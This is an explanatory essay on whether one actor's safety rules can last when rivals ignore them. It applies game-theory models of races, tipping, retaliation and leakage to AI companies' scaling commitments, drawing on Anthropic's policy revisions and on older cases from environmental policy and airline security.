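# Can one actor's safety norms hold when its competitors do not adopt them?

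## What does it mean for one actor's safety norm to hold?

Companies, sports teams, political parties and governments sometimes bind themselves to a safety rule that their competitors are free to ignore. For example, an AI company may promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards are too weak for the dangers, while a rival promises nothing. If that happens, the company can stop and let the rival overtake it, keep training and break its promise, or rewrite the promise.

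Real companies have been in roughly these positions. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 that tied dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) that the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 and claimed that it came close to the best American models. Its system card, the document that developers publish alongside a model, did not mention any safety tests before release. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* (2025), Shakeel Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing the results. He also argued that if dangerous models are going to exist anyway, a stricter company finds it harder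 to justify withholding its own.

### What counts as a unilateral norm

A unilateral norm is a rule that one actor adopts for itself, at some sacrifice, without requiring its rivals to adopt it. The rule must be stated clearly enough for somebody else to notice when the actor departs from it. If a manager has only a private preference against risky launches, she can cancel one and approve the next without anyone being able to accuse her of a breach.

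A conditional commitment binds an actor only if specified others do the same. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, contains one. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay its own development until it does. Another clause depends on how close competitors are to building such a model, regardless of how they behave. While Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build one, it will delay as needed, until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

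In an agreement, each side makes its promise in return for the other's, so if one breaks its promise, the other usually no longer has to keep its own. A law binds even competitors who never consented to it, and an authority outside the competition can punish those who break it.

A lone adopter does not fit easily into the philosophy of social norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people sustain a norm when they prefer to conform provided that others do, and believe that others will. A lone adopter lacks grounds for that belief. Either it would keep the rule regardless of what others do, or it is hoping they will adopt the rule later, which they may not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reasoned in the second way when the company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety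 promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026), he told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

### Standards and penalties

A norm has a standard, which is what the actor must do or avoid. It may also have a penalty, which the actor imposes on itself or its own members for a breach. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) makes a similar distinction. It divides institutional statements into who must act, whether the act is required or forbidden, what the act is, when the statement applies, and an "or else". It calls a statement with an "or else" a rule and one without it a norm, whereas here "norm" covers both. *What is an institution?*, by the blogger yichabod, illustrates the scheme with villagers who must keep their animals off the irrigation channels in harvest season or face a fine.

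An AI company's promise can easily be put in the same form: the company must not train a stronger model while its safeguards fall short, or else it faces some penalty. Under Anthropic's current policy, staff can report suspected breaches, the company will investigate and take "appropriate and proportional corrective action", and the board receives quarterly updates, but Anthropic has not specified in advance anything it would forfeit.

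An actor that adopts a safety standard alone has an obvious reason to leave the penalty for breaking it vague. The standard already puts the actor at a disadvantage to its rival, and a penalty adds to that disadvantage. For example, a club that forbids its players to make dangerous tackles gives up a tactic, and if it benches a player for making one, it loses the player too. A regulator that takes over the standard avoids this problem because it can impose the penalty from outside and on everyone.

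### Four outcomes

A norm *holds* when the actor that set it keeps it under pressure. It *spreads* when rivals or regulators adopt it. It *erodes* when the actor weakens it by revising it or making exceptions, and *collapses* when the actor abandons it.

The words "under pressure" are important to the first definition because compliance at reasonable cost, though worth having, is weak evidence of what a company would do at a high cost. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, reported that it had put its third tier of safeguards into effect alone and at reasonable cost. It activated these safeguards, which deal mainly with chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. It doubted that it could do the same with higher tiers, some of which it thought might be impossible for a single company to implement.

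Outsiders can't easily tell whether a safety norm is eroding. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one of the intervals between comprehensive evaluations from three to six months' worth of improvements to a trained model. It said the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better testing. That may well be right, but the change also made the rule easier to keep. Readers may also disagree about what Anthropic originally promised. Anthropic says its policy was always a "living document", but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company to the mast.

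Whether a norm spreads depends on what other actors do, so spreading can accompany any of the other outcomes. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish such frameworks. Anthropic listed these successes in the same announcement that replaced its own policy. The laws required developers to publish a framework but did not include the promise to stop, which Anthropic itself no longer made in its original form. An actor may also keep a burdensome rule for years while no rival follows. Its norm has then held, but the danger may have moved to its rivals.

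### Two games

Whether rivals have any reason to follow depends on what each side gains from restraint. Game theorists use two simple models to distinguish the main possibilities. In the tables below, a company and its rival each choose restraint or racing. The first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is the rival's.

The prisoner's dilemma is a situation in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would gain from joint restraint.

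| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| Company races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival restrains itself, the company gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraint. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. Racing is better by one point either way, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 4 each would get if both restrained themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation payoff for defecting alone, R is the reward for joint cooperation, P is the punishment for joint defection, and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

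In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash commented that this did not show that defecting is irrational in a single round, because players in a game that goes on indefinitely can respond to each other's earlier moves.

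In an assurance game, each side prefers to restrain itself if enough others do too. In the usual example, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. The payoffs here come from *The Stag Hunt*, a LessWrong post.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Company races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This table differs from the first only in the payoff for racing alone, which has fallen from 5 to 2. The company now does best to match its rival, showing restraint if the rival does and racing if the rival races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. The company's best choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to show restraint. If it puts that probability at *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint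 is better when *p* exceeds one third.

In an assurance game, a lone adopter may get its rival to adopt a safety rule too just by convincing the rival that it will follow the rule itself. This doesn't work in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the rival gains by racing even if it is certain the adopter will hold back.

Writers on AI disagree about which game applies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence, at an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause. The result depends heavily on how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be, compared with the value of winning safely. When both rate the loss low, racing is the only stable outcome, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this region. When both rate it high enough, both pause. In between, one region works as an assurance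 game, and in another the leading state pauses while the trailing one races. Neither small table can produce that last result, since both treat the two sides as equals. The preprint has not undergone peer review, and it concerns states, which, unlike companies, do not risk losing customers.

Other recent work also treats who is ahead as important. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose how fast to develop. In one pattern of play it examines, the firm behind always races, while the leader runs to a chosen distance beyond the safety threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The player who had progressed further at the end won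 100 units of experimental currency, but a winner who had chosen the unsafe option risked a setback that wiped out the whole payoff. Falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option. Within each round that option was dominant, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the game only partly resembles that dilemma because mutual unsafe play did not in itself hurt the players within a round.

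### Costs and returns

The numbers in such tables combine losses and gains, and the losses tend to come first. A company that holds back a product loses sales to any competitor that releases one, and may lose its technical lead. Engineers who want to work on the most capable systems may then leave for the new leader. A political party that gives up an effective campaign method can lose the election.

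In late 2026, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that a six-week delay is substantial when leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Such a delay would equal nearly half of a three-month lead.

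An actor that adopts a safety norm alone may also make political enemies. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*.

The benefits of keeping a safety norm include the trust of customers and the public, easier recruitment, lower liability if something goes wrong, and influence over the rules that governments later write. Publishing a promise can also add liability, since a company that breaks it may face a complaint that it misled people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes the hope of getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. His evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) is mostly about hiring. He asks recruits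 who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If so, recruits care less about the practice than rivals are led to believe.

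Influence over rules attracts the most suspicion. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) argues that the regulation Amodei wants would burden newcomers and protect established firms such as his own. Albergotti judged the company's worries sincere. Sincerity may matter less to a norm's durability than either side supposes, because the definition requires a company to give something up, and the company can still gain more than it gives up. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above restraint brought the company two extra points in trust and recruits, whatever the rival did. Restraint would then earn it 6 points, compared with 5 for racing, if the rival restrained itself, and 2 points, compared with 1, if the rival raced. The company would keep its rule out of self-interest alone. With more than two competitors, whether restraint benefits the company also depends on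 the smallest viable coalition, which is the smallest number of adopters who do better by restraining themselves together than if nobody did.

### What known cases can show

Models can show what would follow from a set of payoffs, but the payoffs themselves have to come from experience, and the longest experience is in sport, politics and older industries. The known cases from those fields were recorded because something memorable happened. Records rarely include a club that tried a stricter rule for one season and quietly dropped it, or a firm whose rule became so ordinary that nobody remembers who first kept it alone. Since the missing cases include both failures and successes, the success rate among known cases could be too high or too low, and it cannot be used as the odds that the next norm will hold.

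A well-documented case can still show how a norm spread, including who copied whom, after what pressure, and what the adopter gave up before others followed. Even then, the adopter's own account needs checking. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the order of events is consistent with that. It would be equally consistent with all three companies responding to the same demands from governments and their own staff. Experiments can measure frequencies because the investigators choose the players and count every game, but the players in the AI race experiment were competing for only 100 units of laboratory money.

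## When does it pay to keep a rule that rivals ignore?

Suppose five firms each choose between Safe and Fast development. Every firm gains 2 points for each firm that is Safe, itself included, because careful work by any firm makes a disaster less likely for all of them. A firm that chooses Safe also loses 5 points. If only one firm does so, it gets 2 − 5 = −3, while its four Fast rivals get 2 each. The five firms together gain 5 points, but the firm that adopted the rule is worse off.

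If *m* firms are Safe, each of them gets 2*m* − 5. Two adopters get −1 each, three get 1 each and five get 5 each. Since everyone gets 0 when nobody is Safe, the smallest viable coalition has k = 3 firms. Each member still has a reason to leave, because it would lose the 2 points that its own restraint brought it but save 5, gaining 3 however many others stay. It gets 8 instead of 5 if four other firms stay Safe. If it leaves a group of three, it gets 4 instead of 1, and the two remaining firms drop to −1 each.

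A private return can remove the temptation here, as it did in the two-company prisoner's dilemma. Suppose being Safe also earns a firm 4 points in trust and recruits that its rivals do not share. A lone adopter now gets 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, more than the 0 it would get by staying Fast. Any private return above 3 would be enough.

Without the private return, adopting can still become worthwhile if the cost of being Safe falls by 2 points for each rival that has already adopted. This could happen if early adopters pay for research that later ones can copy. The cost is then 5 for the first adopter, 3 for the second, 1 for the third and zero after that. Since a firm's own restraint is worth 2 points to it, a firm gains by adopting once two rivals have done so.

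| Rivals already Safe | Fast | Safe, original example | Safe, private return of 4 | Safe, falling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 10 |

With falling costs, the first adopter still loses 3 points. If two actors adopt, each gets 1 point but would get 2 by leaving, while each of the three outsiders gets 4 but would get 5 by joining. If an outsider joins before a member leaves, the other outsiders will want to follow, and once all five are Safe, nobody gains by leaving. If a member leaves first, the other member will soon leave too.

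### Schelling's analysis

The idea of k comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he studied either-or choices that affect other people, beginning with ice hockey players who went without helmets because the others did. He extended the prisoner's dilemma to many people by setting four conditions. Everyone faces the same choice with the same payoffs. One option is best for each person whatever the others do. Each person does better when more of the others forgo that option. Finally, there is some number k, greater than 1, such that if k people forgo it, they do better than if nobody had. The original five-firm example meets all four conditions.

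Whether a rule benefits its adopters depends both on k and on how much damage outsiders do. Schelling compares a lighthouse with a limit on whaling. If enough shipowners share the cost of a lighthouse, they come out ahead no matter how many others use the light for free. But if enough ships hunt whales without limit, the ships that hold back will not be better off for it, however many there are. The five-firm example resembles the lighthouse, since a sixth firm that stayed Fast would take nothing away from the adopters. A rule meant to prevent a disaster that any single company could cause is closer to the whaling case. Leakage, in which the activity one company gives up moves to another, makes it closer still.

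A coalition can also be too large to attract the remaining firms. Once three of the five firms have committed to Safe, the two outsiders get 6 each. They would get only 5 each if both joined, so they have no reason to join even if they could bind each other to do it. The three could threaten to disband unless the others joined, and disbanding would leave the outsiders with 0. That threat might well work, but it makes the three firms' commitment to Safe conditional. A firm that has convinced everyone it will stay Safe regardless cannot make the threat credibly.

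When costs fall as more firms adopt, the two stable outcomes are that every firm is Safe and that none is. Firms can then get stuck at the worse one, each waiting for the others to switch. Schelling pointed out that this situation may differ from a prisoner's dilemma only in the number of people. In the falling-cost column, with only two firms, each would get 1 if both were Safe and 2 by leaving, so neither would stay. With three, each would get 5 if all were Safe and only 4 by leaving, so all would stay. Having more rivals makes restraint easier here, provided that enough of them adopt it.

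Schelling added that a milder option can lead people to a stricter one. If a modest precaution is worth its cost, many firms may adopt it, and their restraint may then make the full rule worth adopting. The modest precaution then disappears. He also noted that the payoff of a choice can depend on how it comes about. People may think less of a baseball player who chooses to wear a batting helmet, but nobody thinks him timid if his league requires it. A firm that adopts a safety rule alone may suffer in the same way if customers or investors take its caution as a sign of weakness.

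### Interdependent security and tipping

A precaution may be worth less to a firm when its rivals take none. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) give the example of an airline that screens its own passengers' bags but can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that screens nothing.

Suppose that a bomb would cost either of two airlines 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 10 per cent chance of a bomb arriving in its own passengers' bags. If the other airline does not screen, there is a separate 20 per cent chance of one arriving in a bag transferred from it. When the other airline screens, screening cuts the risk from 10 per cent to zero, which saves an expected 100. When the other airline does not, screening cuts the combined risk from 28 per cent to 20 per cent, which saves only 80. If screening costs 90, each airline should do it only if the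 other does. Each pays 90 if both screen, compared with an expected loss of 280 if neither does. But an airline that screens alone pays 90 and still expects to lose 200, for a total of 290.

Kunreuther and Heal found that, over a wide range of costs and risks, identical actors either all protect themselves or none do. When enough others are unprotected, an actor sometimes gains almost nothing by protecting itself.

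A few actors can sometimes move everyone from one outcome to the other. In *Social Reinforcement*, Heal and Kunreuther (2007) imagine ten agents choosing between an old practice and a new one. An agent gets 4 if it keeps the old practice, or 1 for every other adopter if it switches. Five must switch before anyone else wants to. Each remaining agent would then get at least 5 by switching, so the rest switch too. Heal and Kunreuther call the first five a tipping set.

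In the most interesting example, the agents are unequal. Under the old practice, agent 1 gets 0.91, agent 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for agent 10. If agent 10 switches alone, agent 1 can get 1 instead of 0.91 and follows. Agent 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the cascade continues until everyone has switched. No other agent can start a full cascade. If agent 5 switches first, the four agents below it follow, but agent 6 does not, because it would get 5 by switching and gets 5.46 under the old practice.

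Agent 10, the only agent that can change everyone's behaviour, has the most to lose. It gets nothing while it waits for the others to adopt the rule, and 9 once they have, down from 9.1 before it adopted. Heal and Kunreuther describe universal adoption as an equilibrium, but on their own figures agent 10 would gain 0.1 by switching back, and the others would then switch back one by one. Universal adoption therefore depends on agent 10 keeping the rule at a small permanent loss.

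Most of the real cases in Heal and Kunreuther (2007), *Modeling interdependent risks*, involve falling costs. Mercedes-Benz first put air bags in a limited number of cars at a very high average cost, and mass production made them cheaper once other manufacturers followed. In the paper, the smallest coalition that can tip an equilibrium is also the cheapest one, so the cheapest way for a government to spread a precaution in such a situation would be to pay that coalition to adopt it.

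### Retaliation

So far each firm has chosen only once. If the same five firms meet repeatedly, they can agree to stay Safe until one goes Fast, and then all go Fast forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. In the original example, a firm that leaves gets 8 in that round and 0 afterwards. If *d* is the probability that another round follows, staying is worth 5 + 5*d* + 5*d*² + … = 5/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 8 when *d* is above 3/8. A coalition of only three is more fragile. Each member gets 1 per round and could get 4 by leaving, so *d* must be above 3/4.

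This argument supports conditional commitments much better than unilateral norms. The threat works because the other firms will stop being Safe if a rival does. A firm that stays Safe whatever happens cannot punish rivals this way and must find another way, such as refusing to do business with them.

Punishing a defector also lowers the punisher's own score. Suppose a firm can give up 1 point to make a defector lose 4. One punisher would be enough to cancel the 3 points gained by leaving, but each of the four remaining firms would rather another firm did it. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms as an answer, meaning norms of punishing those who fail to punish. If a firm that lets a defector off also loses 4 points, it does better to give up 1 point and punish. This requires a group whose members watch each other. A lone adopter has no such group to enforce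 its rule on rivals or on itself.

A decisive prize weakens retaliation of any kind. If *d* is 0.9, staying Safe is worth 50 points. A firm that leaves gets 8 at once, so the threat of retaliation deters it unless leaving brings something else worth more than 42. A lead that nobody can overturn might easily be worth more than that, and once a firm has one, its rivals can no longer threaten it. Retaliation also deters less as the race nears its end, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish anyone.

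The danger of a shared catastrophe has the opposite effect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that choose how fast to develop, where a disaster would end both firms' profits. The likelihood of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm's development has outpaced safety. The threat of racing forever can keep both firms restrained if both prefer permanent restraint to permanent racing and the danger is low enough for the threat to be credible.

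The paper measures the danger of racing as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, rising risk. Its formulas give two cutoffs for this rate. In one of its examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, permanent restraint cannot last. Between 0.5 and 1, firms may end up either racing or holding back. Above 1, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable. Even if its rival never slows down, a leader gains by slowing down for a while, because the time out of danger is worth more to it than the part of its lead it loses.

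In the middle range, a firm that slows alone earns less than it would by racing, but the difference can be small. With the danger at 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately. A small private return could cover that loss of about 1.5 per cent. A trailing firm can't reduce the danger by slowing, because the danger depends on the leader.

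All this assumes that each firm can see the other's progress. If companies hide new models until release, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. If safety again advances at half of top speed, a six-month delay gives a firm that races in secret a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, joint restraint fails once the delay passes a certain length. The paper therefore suggests that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their unreleased models.

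### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

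A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But it also adds *x* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. Teams are more careful when μ is high because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

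Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
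| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the danger, and adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

More surprisingly, the risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. At full enmity, the risk can be highest when every team knows everyone's capability. With two teams and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if they know nothing, 33 per cent if each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both. The last figure is higher because a leader who sees a close rival takes more risks. Roussel and colleagues likewise cite a model in which more uncertainty about relative capability makes a moratorium stable in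 more cases.

This seems to contradict the case for transparency in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, but teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use it to catch a rival that has started racing.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a team that adopts full safety alone, but their assumptions imply what would happen to it. In the first row, two hostile teams that do not know their own capability both choose *s* = 0.5. Each wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, for an average payoff of 0.25. If one team adopts full safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight. When it wins, its AI always succeeds, but its average payoff still falls by half, to 0.125.

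The result reverses if the rival knows about the rule and believes it. The rival no longer needs to take so much risk to win, and its best choice is a safety level of about 0.82. The careful team then wins a third of the time and gets a payoff of 0.33, more than it got when both cut corners. The chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent. In this model, a rule that loses against a rival whose behaviour is fixed can benefit the team that keeps it when the rival responds by taking less risk.

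Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic for a company deciding today whether to keep a rule. An AI company that comes second can still sell its models. A reputation for safety may also bring it customers, while in the model safety only slows a team down. The model also assumes that any team can choose complete safety, which is too optimistic given Anthropic's doubts about implementing its higher tiers of safeguards alone.

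### Commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which two competitors can bind each other. In each round, a competitor acts safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is cheaper and moves *v* times as fast, but a competitor that does it may suffer a setback and lose everything it has gained. Competitors imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread through the population.

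When the final prize is large, two unsafe competitors earn more than two safe ones if *v* times their chance of avoiding a setback exceeds 1. With *v* = 1.5, the risk of a setback must be below one third. Han and colleagues call unsafe work desirable in that range and want regulators to leave it alone. When the risk is above about 78 per cent, safe behaviour spreads without help. Between those two levels, unsafe behaviour spreads even though the competitors would do better if both were safe.

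Before the race, each competitor can promise to act safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it. If one then breaks it, the other or an institution can punish the violator by slowing it down. In one version, a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to cut a violator's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. This reduces unsafe behaviour in the middle range of risk without discouraging it where the risk is low. When punishment is weaker, some competitors promise safety and then break their word.

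These voluntary commitments are conditional, since the strategy that does best in much of the middle range acts unsafely whenever its opponent refuses to commit. The strategy closest to a unilateral norm, which always acts safely without making a commitment, becomes dominant only when the risk of a setback is high. In earlier work on the same race without commitments, the range in which safety spreads on its own disappears as the number of competitors grows.

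The two models differ most in who suffers from a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a careless winner ruins the outcome for every team, while in Han and colleagues' race, the setback destroys only the careless competitor's gains. Neither model counts harm to the public separately. Han and colleagues call low-risk unsafe work collectively preferred in the sense that the competitors earn more from it. If the same work also put outsiders at risk, it could be undesirable well below the one-third threshold. Han and colleagues also assume that somebody can detect a broken promise and slow the violator down, but one AI company usually has no power to do that to another.

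An experiment with people playing a similar race casts some doubt on how closely behaviour follows these thresholds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, unsafe work was also 1.5 times as fast as safe work. Under Han and colleagues' thresholds, unsafe behaviour would spread at a 60 per cent risk and safe behaviour at a 90 per cent risk, but the experiment found no significant difference in unsafe choices between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Its races were much shorter and its risk grew with each player's share of unsafe choices, so the thresholds may not carry over exactly. An evolutionary model with strategies that respond to the rival's last move reproduced the overall pattern, but it fitted best when higher earnings had only a weak influence on which strategies spread.

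## Does going first change what rivals do?

The value of a safety rule can depend on how rivals respond to it. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, full safety hurt a team that adopted it alone unless its rival took less risk in response. A rival can also do more of whatever the careful company has given up.

### Leakage

Suppose an AI company turns down 100 contracts because it considers them too dangerous, and its rivals take 60 of them. Leakage, *r*, is the share of one actor's restraint that rivals undo by taking up the restricted activity themselves. Here *r* is 0.6, so the company has prevented only 40 of the contracts. Each unit of restraint has a net effect of 1 − *r*. If *r* is 1, the rivals cancel out the restraint completely. If they instead copy the company and turn down 20 contracts of their own, *r* is −0.2 and the total falls by 120.

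This formula measures the reduction in contracts rather than in harm. If a contract does *d* times as much harm in a rival's hands, the net reduction in harm is 1 − *rd*. When *r* is 0.6 and rivals are twice as dangerous, the result is −0.2, so refusing increases total harm. The more careful a company is compared with its rivals, the less leakage it takes for refusing to do more harm than good.

Rivals can also undo restraint without taking over anyone's business. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to emission changes elsewhere into free riding, leakage and an income effect. If others cut emissions, a country may free ride by cutting less itself. Leakage occurs when polluting production moves to that country. Trade can also change the country's income, and therefore how much it will pay for a cleaner environment.

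### Hoel's model

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, showed that when one country cuts emissions by more than its economic interest justifies, others can free ride by cutting less, which offsets its efforts. Every country benefits from the total cuts, whoever makes them, but pays only for its own. Each further cut is worth less and costs more than the one before.

Suppose two countries each get a benefit of 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 from total cuts of *Q*, and each pays *q*²/2 for its own cuts of *q*. A small additional cut is worth 12 − *Q* to the country that makes it and costs *q*, so each country cuts 4 units. If the first country cuts 6 instead, the second does best to reduce its own cuts to 3. The total rises only from 8 to 9, so the second country has undone half of the first's 2 extra units. The first country's payoff falls from 56 to 49.5, and the second's rises from 56 to 63.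 Four such rivals would together undo 80 per cent of the extra cuts.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) gives the general formula for a single rival's response in this kind of model. For each additional unit that one country cuts, the other changes its own cuts by *B*″/(*C*″ − *B*″), where *B*″ is the rate at which the value of a further cut changes, which is negative, and *C*″ is the rate at which the cost of a further cut rises. The result always lies between −1 and 0, so the rival offsets part of the first country's extra cut but never all of it.

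Restraint can backfire if the countries negotiate later. In the example, the first country is worse off without an agreement than it was before, and the second is better off, so the second can hold out for better terms. *Leadership and following in a public bad experiment* (van der Heijden and Moxnes, 2000) reports Hoel's finding that unilateral restraint lowers total emissions when countries act separately but can raise or lower them when countries bargain. According to Brandt, Hoel concluded that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to push their government to cut emissions alone.

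These results depend on the assumptions that countries pursue only their narrow economic interests and that one country's cuts make further cuts less valuable to the others. Hoel explicitly left out the possibility that other countries might imitate the first. The second assumption fails for the airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's example, where screening bags is worth more to one airline if the other also screens. If AI safeguards work the same way, a company that adopts one gives its rivals more reason to adopt it too.

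### What an example can reveal

A rival may also reject a safeguard because it overestimates the cost. Suppose a safeguard saves any firm that uses it 4 points in legal liability and costs every firm either 2 or 8 points. The rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cost is 2. It therefore expects to pay 6.2 points, more than the 4 it would save, and rejects the safeguard.

Another firm has tested the safeguard and knows its true cost, which the rival does not. Before that cost, the informed firm gains 4 points from adopting the safeguard, plus 3 more if the rival adopts it too. If the cost is 2, the informed firm gains by going first. If the cost is 8, adopting the safeguard to mislead the rival would leave it with 4 − 8 + 3 = −1. The rival can therefore infer from the firm's example that the cost is low, and follow. But if the informed firm stood to gain 5 points from the rival's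 adoption, bluffing would bring it 1 point, and the rival would have reason to distrust the example.

In *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, Hermalin (1998) studied how a leader can get rational people to follow her even though she has an incentive to mislead them. In his account of leading by example, the leader knows more than her followers and convinces them that effort is worthwhile by working hard herself. By this reasoning, an AI company that publishes a promise reveals little about what it will cost to keep. Anthropic revealed more when it put its third tier of safeguards into effect and reported that the cost was reasonable, although those safeguards might be more expensive for a company with fewer staff or different customers.

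Brandt applied a similar idea to countries. In his model, a country can pay to find out what emission cuts cost, but it can prove what it has learned only by making the cuts. If costs are the same everywhere and turn out to be low, the country can gain by going first. The less closely costs are related across countries, the less likely this is to work. If costs are unrelated, a country would rather appear to have high costs, because the others will then make larger cuts.

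Brandt also found a version of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated what the prize is worth. If countries differ in how strongly they expect others to respond, the most optimistic country goes first, and it has probably overestimated the response. An AI company that adopts a rule mainly because it expects rivals to follow could make the same mistake.

A rival may follow even if it learns nothing about costs, because refusing can now bring pressure it did not face before. Once one company publishes its safety tests, customers can ask other companies for theirs, employees can ask why their own employer has none, and a regulator can point to a working example. Van der Heijden and Moxnes expected environmental groups to use leading countries in this way.

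### Conditional cooperators

Some people follow an example even when they lose money by doing so. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested this with 44 students at the University of Zurich, in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so the group received 1.6 tokens while the contributor lost 0.6. The students stated how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. They played only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

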